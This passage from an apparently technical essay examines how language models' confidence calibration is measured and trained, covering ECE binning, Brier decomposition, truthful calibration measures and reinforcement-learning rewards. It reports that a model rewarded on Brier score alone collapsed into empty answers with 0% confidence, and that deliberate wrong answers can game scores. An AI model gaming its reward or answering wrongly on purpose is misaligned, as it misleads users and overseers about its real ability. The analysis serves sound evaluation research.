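| 0.82 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

With bin edges at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each row has its own bin and ECE is 0.115. If we move the edge at 0.8 to 0.75, the two middle rows share a bin with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80%. Their opposite errors cancel, and ECE drops to 0.025. The RMS calibration error also drops, from 0.132 to 0.035, while the Brier score stays at 0.160.

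Either ECE could be closer to the truth. If the true accuracy in both middle rows were 80%, there would be an 11% chance of getting all ten answers right and a 12% chance of getting six or fewer right. The difference between the rows could therefore be luck, which is counted as miscalibration when the rows are in separate bins. The difference could also be real, in which case putting both rows in one bin hides it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies the same two sources of error. Narrower bins reduce cancellation but contain fewer answers, so luck has a larger effect.

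### Other choices that change the number

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can make calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 ImageNet images not used for recalibration. The RMS calibration error appeared to be 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

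The number of bins can also reverse a ranking. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a small image classifier trained on different amounts of data. Changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 reversed whether the better predictors had lower or higher calibration error. Smaller changes can leave a ranking intact. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), the ranking of recalibration methods stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins. Segmentation models classify every pixel of an image, so there were probably enough predictions to limit the effect of chance.

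Most researchers use bins of equal width, but most of a confident model's answers fall in the top bin, leaving the others nearly empty. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with realistic confidences and found that bins with equal numbers of answers consistently gave less biased estimates. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses such bins and bases the number of bins on the size of the test, which gives 11 for 1,000 questions.

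Two models can rank differently depending on whether the gaps between confidence and accuracy are averaged as absolute values, as in ECE, or squared, as in RMS calibration error. A model that is six percentage points off on every answer scores 0.06 on both. A model that is perfectly calibrated on 90% of its answers and 40 points off on the rest has a lower ECE (0.04) but a higher RMS calibration error (0.13).

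Calibration error can be much smaller when it is measured over all the options instead of only the top answer. Suppose an image classifier with 1,000 equally common categories is always 90% confident in its top answer and right 80% of the time. Its top-answer RMS calibration error is 0.10. Computing the error separately for each category and taking the root mean square across categories gives about 0.003, because nearly all the probabilities are close to zero and almost correct.

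Calibration error also depends on where the confidence comes from, as Matta and colleagues' comparison of three methods showed. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to state a confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Because stated confidences take so few values, researchers can group answers by the exact number, which keeps errors at different confidences from cancelling out. The rarer numbers still have too few answers to estimate accuracy precisely.

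### Luck looks like miscalibration

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and its true accuracy is 80%. The share it gets right has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. On average, this share differs from 80% by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.032. ECE uses the absolute difference, so chance results above and below 80% both raise it. If the confidences vary slightly around 80% and we sort the answers into ten bins of ten, the expected ECE rises to about 0.097.

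Roelofs and colleagues found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. In their simulations, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. The human volunteer's ECE on ConfidenceBench's 200 questions was 0.053. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same Brier score could expect an ECE of up to about 0.06 with ten equally filled bins.

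Luck also affects Murphy's terms. In a bin with n_b answers, true accuracy p_b and average confidence c_b, the expected squared gap is

(p_b − c_b)² + p_b(1 − p_b) / n_b.

The second part is sampling variance. Weighting each bin by its share of the n answers and adding up the bins inflates the calibration term by Σ_b p_b(1 − p_b) / n, which grows with the number of bins. Luck also makes the bins' accuracies differ from one another, and this inflates resolution by nearly the same amount. For the 100 answers in ten bins, the expected values are:

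| Term | True value | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 0.0160 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.1584 |
| Brier score | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |

The three errors cancel, so the Brier score is unbiased. But the model appears to have an RMS calibration error of about 0.13, and its confidence appears to separate right answers from wrong ones even though it doesn't.

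Bröcker, and separately Ferro and Fricker, published a correction for weather forecasts in 2012. It subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance from each bin's squared gap:

corrected squared gap = (acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)

After the correction, a bin of ten answers with 80% confidence and eight right has a value of −0.018. Negative values like this offset the bins where luck produced a large gap, so the average is right. Resolution needs nearly the same deduction, which leaves the Brier score unchanged. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) arrived at the same correction for medical predictions. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to it. For ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they offer only a rule of thumb.

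Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which chooses the number of bins from the data. Their "sweep" starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises steadily with confidence. They used it to choose among three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. The sweep gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true error in seven cases, compared with three for the usual 15 equal-width bins. The older correction was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models. The sweep also assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is less certain for stated confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) nevertheless adopts it for language models because ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins.

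*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted curve from confidence to accuracy. To estimate ECE, the curve only has to be on the correct side of each confidence, above it where the model is underconfident and below it where the model is overconfident. The curve is most likely to be on the wrong side where the model is almost calibrated, and mistakes there hardly change the estimate.

### When a tiny change makes the error jump

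Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, point out that a tiny change in confidence can greatly change ECE, a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose a model gives 50% confidence to every answer and is right half the time. Its ECE is zero. If it instead gives 49.9% to every wrong answer and 50.1% to every right one, its exact ECE jumps to 0.499, while its Brier score only falls from 0.250 to 0.249.

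Binned ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.499 for half of the cases, all of which are negative, and 0.501 for the other half, all of which are positive. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives an ECE of 0.499. Fifteen equal-width bins put both groups in the middle bin, where the average prediction and the fraction of positives are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0.

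Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the model's distance from perfect calibration, meaning the smallest average change in confidence that would make it calibrated. Here the distance is at most 0.001. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

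The smooth calibration error is a practical substitute. It gives each answer a weight w(c) between −1 and 1 that depends on its confidence c, and looks for the weights that maximise the average of

w(c) × (y − c),

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the weights could jump freely from −1 to 1, the maximum would be the exact ECE. The smooth version requires that they change by no more than the confidence does. Between 49.9% and 50.1%, the weight can change by only 0.002, so the error is about 0.0005 instead of 0.499.

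The smooth calibration error still depends on accuracy. A constant weight of 1 or −1 is always allowed, so the error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is also the lower bound for ECE.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend either a related measure that compares pairs of answers with similar confidence, or ordinary binning with two changes: shifting all the bin edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting ECE. The sum is a loose upper limit on the distance from calibration. For example, an ECE of 0.03 with ten equal bins guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.13.

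In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of biological results using smooth calibration error, which doesn't require bins. Of the three models they trained, the one with the best Brier score, 0.177, had a smooth calibration error of 0.066, about twice that of the other two. So Brier score and calibration error can disagree even without binning.

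### Scores that reward misreporting

Calibration error can also be lower for a dishonest forecaster than for an honest one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. If we group only identical forecasts, each honest forecast is alone in its group and at least one third away from the outcome, so ECE is at least 0.33. A forecaster who says 50% every time has one large group and an expected ECE of about 0.013 on 1,000 events. Binning reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that for the standard measures, including smooth calibration error, replacing every forecast with the forecaster's average forecast never increases the error.

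*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced the requirement that honest forecasts should get the best expected score, or nearly so. The Brier score satisfies it but isn't zero for every calibrated model. Hartline and colleagues constructed the first calibration measure that satisfies it exactly. Their main change is to weight each bin's squared gap by (n_b/n)² instead of n_b/n. Luck then contributes the same amount however we group the answers. For the 100 answers at 80%, that amount is 0.0016 with either one bin or ten, whereas with the usual weights it rises from 0.0016 with one bin to 0.016 with ten. Their preferred version divides the forecasts into two bins at a threshold and averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

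Lu and colleagues extended this to questions with several options. For top-answer confidence, they had to add a small term for the error rate, because a model could otherwise improve its score by choosing an answer to which it assigned a low probability. Among perfectly calibrated models, such a measure reflects only chance, which contributes less when the forecasts are more informative. The rankings in their experiment therefore followed predictive quality with both 5 and 2,000 bins. This helps users, but it reintroduces some of the dependence on capability that safety researchers wanted to avoid. That dependence shrinks as the test set grows.

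A forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast can also cheat by using later forecasts to offset earlier errors. Suppose they forecast 50% for 100 coin flips and 54 come up heads. If they then forecast 50% for eight events they know won't happen, the observed frequency becomes 54 out of 108, exactly 50%. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure able to tell calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can remove every incentive to cheat this way, although a measure can make the possible gain extremely small. A model that takes a fixed test without feedback can't use this method.

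### Which score has the better signal-to-noise ratio?

Ren and colleagues write that the Brier score has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than RMS calibration error, and they recommend RMS calibration error both for comparing models and for comparing techniques on one model. They are right about comparisons between models if "noise" means differences in accuracy and discrimination. Two perfectly calibrated models with constant confidence and accuracies of 70% and 80% differ by 0.05 in Brier score, which is as much as 22 percentage points of miscalibration would add.

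Calibration error can also reveal a small, consistent bias more clearly than the Brier score. Suppose a model reports 85% confidence on 1,000 answers and its true accuracy is 80%. The gap of 0.05 is about four times its standard error of 0.013, but it adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score, whose standard error is 0.009.

The recommendation to use RMS calibration error is weaker when comparing two techniques on a single model. If both techniques group the answers in the same way, refinement cancels, and the difference in Brier score equals the difference in squared RMS calibration error, including any part due to chance. RMS calibration error then has no advantage, and the Brier score doesn't require choosing bins.

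As critics point out, binned calibration error depends on choices that the Brier score doesn't require, and chance biases it upward. The bias also depends on accuracy. With 1,000 answers in 15 equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model with almost constant confidence would appear to have an RMS calibration error of about 0.06 at 60% accuracy, but about 0.03 at 95% accuracy. The more accurate model would look better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated. On a test as large as MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, the two figures shrink to 0.016 and 0.007, too small to matter much. On a test with a few hundred questions, researchers who choose calibration error for its independence from accuracy need to correct this bias.

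## Which score suits which purpose, and how can both be reported?

The Brier score, or another proper score that reflects how serious each kind of error would be, is suited to choosing a model whose probabilities people will act on. Calibration error is better for checking whether confidence needs correcting and for tracking calibration separately from capability. In training, the Brier score is a safe reward only when combined with a reward for correct answers. Comparing models takes several numbers, because neither score alone shows why one model did better.

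### Judging probabilities that people will act on

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration metrics should be used to diagnose a system during development, not to judge how good it is. A calibrated system can be useless, like a forecaster who always reports the average. Researchers usually guard against this by reporting accuracy next to ECE, but those two numbers don't rank two systems when one has higher accuracy and the other has lower ECE, while a proper score does.

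In one comparison, Ferrer and Ramos used CIFAR-10, a test with 10,000 images in ten categories. A recalibrated ResNet-20 classifier had an ECE of 0.008, and an uncorrected RepVGG-A2 classifier had 0.032. They divided each system's log loss by that of a constant forecast, which gave 0.101 for ResNet-20 and 0.092 for RepVGG-A2. The worse-calibrated system therefore had the better probabilities. It also had lower losses in all three decision problems they tried, though the difference was tiny in one.

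A proper score measures usefulness because it adds up the costs of decisions. Suppose users accept an answer if its confidence is above a threshold t and check it otherwise. Accepting a wrong answer costs t, and checking a right one costs 1 − t. (With £5 checks and £50 mistakes, t is 0.9.) A right answer with confidence c is a cost only to users whose threshold is above c, and a wrong one only to users whose threshold is below c. Adding up these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling them gives

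2∫_c^1 (1 − t) dt = (1 − c)² for a right answer, and 2∫_0^c t dt = c² for a wrong one.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, and it equals twice the average loss to users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The calibration term is the part of this loss that comes from misplaced confidence. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the model gave 60 answers 90% confidence and got 80% of them right. It gave the other 40 answers 60% confidence and got 40% of them right. Users with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 or between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore accept answers they should check. Perfect recalibration would not change anyone else's decisions.

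Schneider and colleagues object to the even spread of thresholds because cost ratios are rarely all equally likely in practice. Missing a disease, for example, is usually much worse than treating a healthy patient. They recommend weighting the thresholds by the costs users are likely to face. Ferrer and Ramos prefer log loss for high-stakes uses because it gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, but Schneider and colleagues think it gives far too much weight to cases where one kind of error costs almost nothing. They also prove that ECE doesn't correspond to any weighting of thresholds. Neither ECE nor the Brier score suits picking the k most promising cases from a list, which depends only on the order at the top.

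Ferrer and Ramos conclude that nobody should use calibration metrics to compare systems, but Ren and colleagues recommend using them this way in safety benchmarks. The two papers have different aims. Ferrer and Ramos want to know which probabilities serve a user best, so a more capable model deserves credit for its more informative confidence. Ren and colleagues want a safety benchmark to exclude this credit.

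Ferrer and Ramos also argue that miscalibration matters little once developers find it, because developers can add a recalibration step. This is true for developers with suitable data. But someone reading a chatbot's claim to be 95% sure has no such step, so the calibration of the uncorrected confidence still matters to them.

### Comparing recalibration methods on one model

For diagnosis, Ferrer and Ramos recommend calibration loss, which is the improvement in a proper score when a recalibration step is added. They fit the step on data other than the test answers so that it can't fit chance patterns in them. In one test, a system judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker, which was true of only 2% of the pairs. Its top-answer ECE was 0.018, but its log loss was almost twice that of a constant forecast. Recalibration removed 99.6% of the loss.

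The improvement in Brier score measures calibration alone if the recalibration is one-to-one, meaning that it never maps two different confidences to the same number. Answers that shared a confidence then still share one after recalibration, and no others join them. Each group keeps its accuracy p(c), so the refinement term, the average of p(c)(1 − p(c)), doesn't change. Any difference in Brier score between two such methods is therefore a difference in calibration.

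The table applies three recalibration rules to the 100 answers:

| New confidence for 0.9 and 0.6 | ECE | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.14 | 0.0220 | 0.1920 | 0.2140 |
| 0.85 and 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.0055 | 0.1920 | 0.1975 |
| 0.80 and 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.1920 | 0.1930 |
| 0.64 and 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.2304 | 0.2304 |

The rule in the last row isn't one-to-one. It merges two groups with different accuracies, which gives it the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Histogram binning and isotonic regression can also merge groups, though usually less drastically.

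The choice of bins can also affect the estimated refinement. If a method raises or lowers confidences without changing their order, bins with equal numbers of answers will contain the same answers before and after. Equal-width bins may contain different answers, so the estimated refinement can change even though the true refinement doesn't.

Temperature tuning is a less obvious exception. It is equivalent to raising all the probabilities to the same power and rescaling them to add up to 1. With two options this is one-to-one. With three or more, the new top confidence also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability. Squaring gives these results:

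| Probabilities before | Top confidence before | Top confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

After tuning, the two lists that began with 60% confidence differ by 13 points, and one now has higher confidence than the list that began with 65%. Suppose the two 60% lists are equally common, and the model is right on 50% of the questions with the first and 70% of those with the second. Before tuning, they form one group with a refinement of 0.24. Afterwards, they form two groups with an average refinement of 0.23, so part of the improvement in the top-label Brier score comes from resolution.

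The multiclass Brier score avoids this problem because its refinement term groups answers by their full list of probabilities. Temperature tuning never makes two different lists identical, since raising the tuned probabilities to the reciprocal power and rescaling them to sum to 1 recovers the original list. Tuning therefore changes the multiclass Brier score only by changing calibration.

### Training a model to state its confidence

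In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training strengthens the behavior that earned the most reward. The usual algorithms need a reward for each response, so they can use the Brier score but not ECE, which is defined only for groups of answers.

The Brier score has its own flaw as a reward. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum, zero, when the answer is either certainly right or certainly wrong. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.24, so the model would score better on average by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

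Damani and colleagues add a reward of 1 for a right answer. The expected total is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which always rises with p, so the model does best to give its likeliest answer and report its true chance. A reward of 1 is the smallest that guarantees this. If a right answer earned only 0.5, an answer with a 25% chance would have an expected total of −0.06, and the model would again do better to be wrong on purpose.

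Log loss has the same flaw, and no fixed reward for right answers removes it completely. With a reward of 1, any answer that is less than about 65% likely to be right has a lower expected total than a deliberately wrong one. In a small guessing task that also allowed an invalid answer, a model trained this way gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one text, Damani and colleagues compared these rewards:

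| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Brier score only | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers and log loss | 59.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Training on the Brier score alone started from the model in the first row, and the model soon collapsed into giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. The collapsed model has perfect scores on both measures but is useless. Training with log loss didn't cause a collapse here, so the bad incentive doesn't always take effect.

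The combined Brier reward also improved calibration beyond HotpotQA. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for right answers, and accuracy was slightly higher. For models trained on maths problems instead, ECE was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 without it, at nearly the same accuracy. The gain was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with the combined reward and 0.36 without it.

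The method doesn't always work so easily. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B with only light tuning, and after 437 training steps the model's average stated confidence was still between 91% and 93%. Wang and colleagues suggest this may happen because a model trained this way learns only from confidences it already produces, so if it rarely outputs 40%, it has few chances to be rewarded for it.

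Xi and colleagues' failed run also shows how ECE can mislead when used to monitor training. Between two stretches of the run, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 68.8% and ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.222, while average confidence dropped by only two points. Anyone watching ECE alone would have seen calibration get much worse, when the main change was that the model got fewer questions right.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that Damani and colleagues' reward noticeably reduced accuracy on a set of competition maths problems. They prove that when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, the changes that raise accuracy fastest also worsen calibration. This is consistent with the p² result, which describes the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it.

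To solve this, they reward the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, so that neither reward affects the other part of the response. They also compare confidence with the average result of several attempts at the same question, which is less noisy than a single result. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 for one attempt and 0.125 for the average of 16. A model can't learn from the average alone which of its attempts is right, so they use individual results as well. On five maths tests, the ECE of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy was the same as with training for right answers alone, and 4.3% higher than with the combined reward.

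A model can also learn calibrated confidence that is too coarse for strict uses. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of answers a user could accept, starting with the most confident, with at most 5% of them wrong. On maths problems, this share was 0.8% after training with the combined Brier reward and 42.4% after training with their own reward. Overall accuracy was 73.1% in both cases.

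Their method pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that would keep errors within a given limit. It then rewards the model for placing right answers above the threshold and wrong ones below it, and for using many different confidence values. Repeated values can cause problems under a strict limit. If a model gives its top confidence to 40% of its answers and 6% of those are wrong, a user with a 5% limit can't accept any of them. The contrast between 0.8% and 42.4% may therefore reflect ties at the highest confidence value as much as poor judgement overall.

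Rodriguez and Rohrbach's threshold reward isn't a proper scoring rule. For a fixed threshold, a model that gives an answer more than a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 100% confidence. The resulting confidences are useful for choosing which answers to accept, but they may need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

Another extension, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), makes the training score more like the multiclass score. The model gives several answers to each question, with a confidence for each, and its reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. The model's first answer was right more often than after single-answer training on programming tasks (48% versus 27%), but less often on medical diagnoses (43% versus 55%).

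### A joint report for comparing models

When models differ in accuracy, a single score can't show where an advantage comes from. A short table can. For the 100 answers it would look like this, with approximate 95% intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Mean confidence | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
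| Calibration term | 0.022 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Resolution | 0.038 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Top-label Brier score | 0.214 | 0.16 to 0.27 |
| Brier skill score | 0.071 | −0.1 to 0.2 |

The Brier skill score compares the model with a constant forecast of its own accuracy, which scores a(1 − a):

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / a(1 − a) = (resolution − calibration) / uncertainty

The skill score here is 1 − 0.214/0.2304 = 0.071. The score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for a constant forecast equal to the accuracy, and negative for anything worse than that constant forecast. If the model were perfectly recalibrated, its skill score would rise to 0.0384/0.2304, or 0.17.

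These answers are enough to show that the model is overconfident and that its confidence contains some information. They don't show whether its confidence, used as stated, is better than the constant forecast. With 10,000 answers and the same results, the interval for the skill score would be about a tenth as wide, from 0.06 to 0.09. The correction for sampling variance would lower the calibration term from 0.022 to 0.018.

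Ferrer and Ramos explain how to compute such intervals by bootstrapping. One draws many new sets of answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputes each quantity on every new set, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Any recalibration step fitted as part of the calculation has to be refitted each time. To compare two models on the same questions, one should draw questions at random and keep both models' answers to each, so that differences in question difficulty cancel.

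The skill score removes the advantage that accuracy gives through the uncertainty term. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human volunteer had almost identical Brier scores on ConfidenceBench, but their skill scores are about 0.28, 0.44 and 0.50, which is the reverse of their order by accuracy.

The skill score still reflects discrimination, so if more capable models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, their skill scores will tend to be higher. It also still reflects calibration, but the penalty for miscalibration now depends on accuracy. A calibration error of five percentage points at every confidence level lowers the skill score by 0.01 at 60% accuracy and by 0.05 at 95%. Close to 100% accuracy, the denominator is so small that a minor calibration error can make the skill score strongly negative.

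A model could also raise its skill score by deliberately answering some questions wrongly with 0% confidence, since this improves its Brier score and can make the constant forecast worse. The skill score can therefore mislead when it is reported without accuracy.

The usual baseline for the multiclass Brier score is a constant forecast of how often each option is correct. Ferrer and Ramos divide a model's score by the baseline's score, which makes the result easier to interpret. Because the baseline is the same for every model taking the test, the result ranks the models exactly as the raw score does and follows accuracy just as closely.

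The joint report doesn't make the calibration term independent of accuracy, so readers still need to compare it alongside accuracy and mean confidence.

Some researchers already report calibration and resolution separately. *Beyond Confidence* tested 12 language models on 38 kinds of task and asked them to rate their confidence, effort, ability and other qualities from 1 to 10 after each answer. The study converts the ratings into probabilities and plots calibration error against resolution, so a reader can see whether one kind of rating is better than another because of its calibration or its resolution. Ratings of effort and ability were better calibrated than ratings of confidence. The most informative rating, usually effort or ability, also had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average.

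Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, argue against using separate metrics for answers and confidence when choosing a system. A user will either accept or reject each answer, and needs to know the total loss from those decisions. The ECUASn metric averages this loss over different penalties for rejecting an answer, and a parameter n sets how much weight the higher penalties get. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0, at which confident mistakes weigh most heavily, where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

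For open-ended questions and n = 1, Estienne and colleagues' formula simplifies to the top-label Brier score plus the error rate, or 0.214 + 0.36 = 0.574 for the 100 answers. This is 1 minus the combined reward that Damani and colleagues use in training, so an honest model again does best by giving its most likely answer. Estienne and colleagues are right that a buyer choosing between two models eventually needs one number, and their score removes the incentive to give wrong answers deliberately. But it counts accuracy twice, once directly and once through the Brier score, so it is even less suited to tracking calibration separately from capability.
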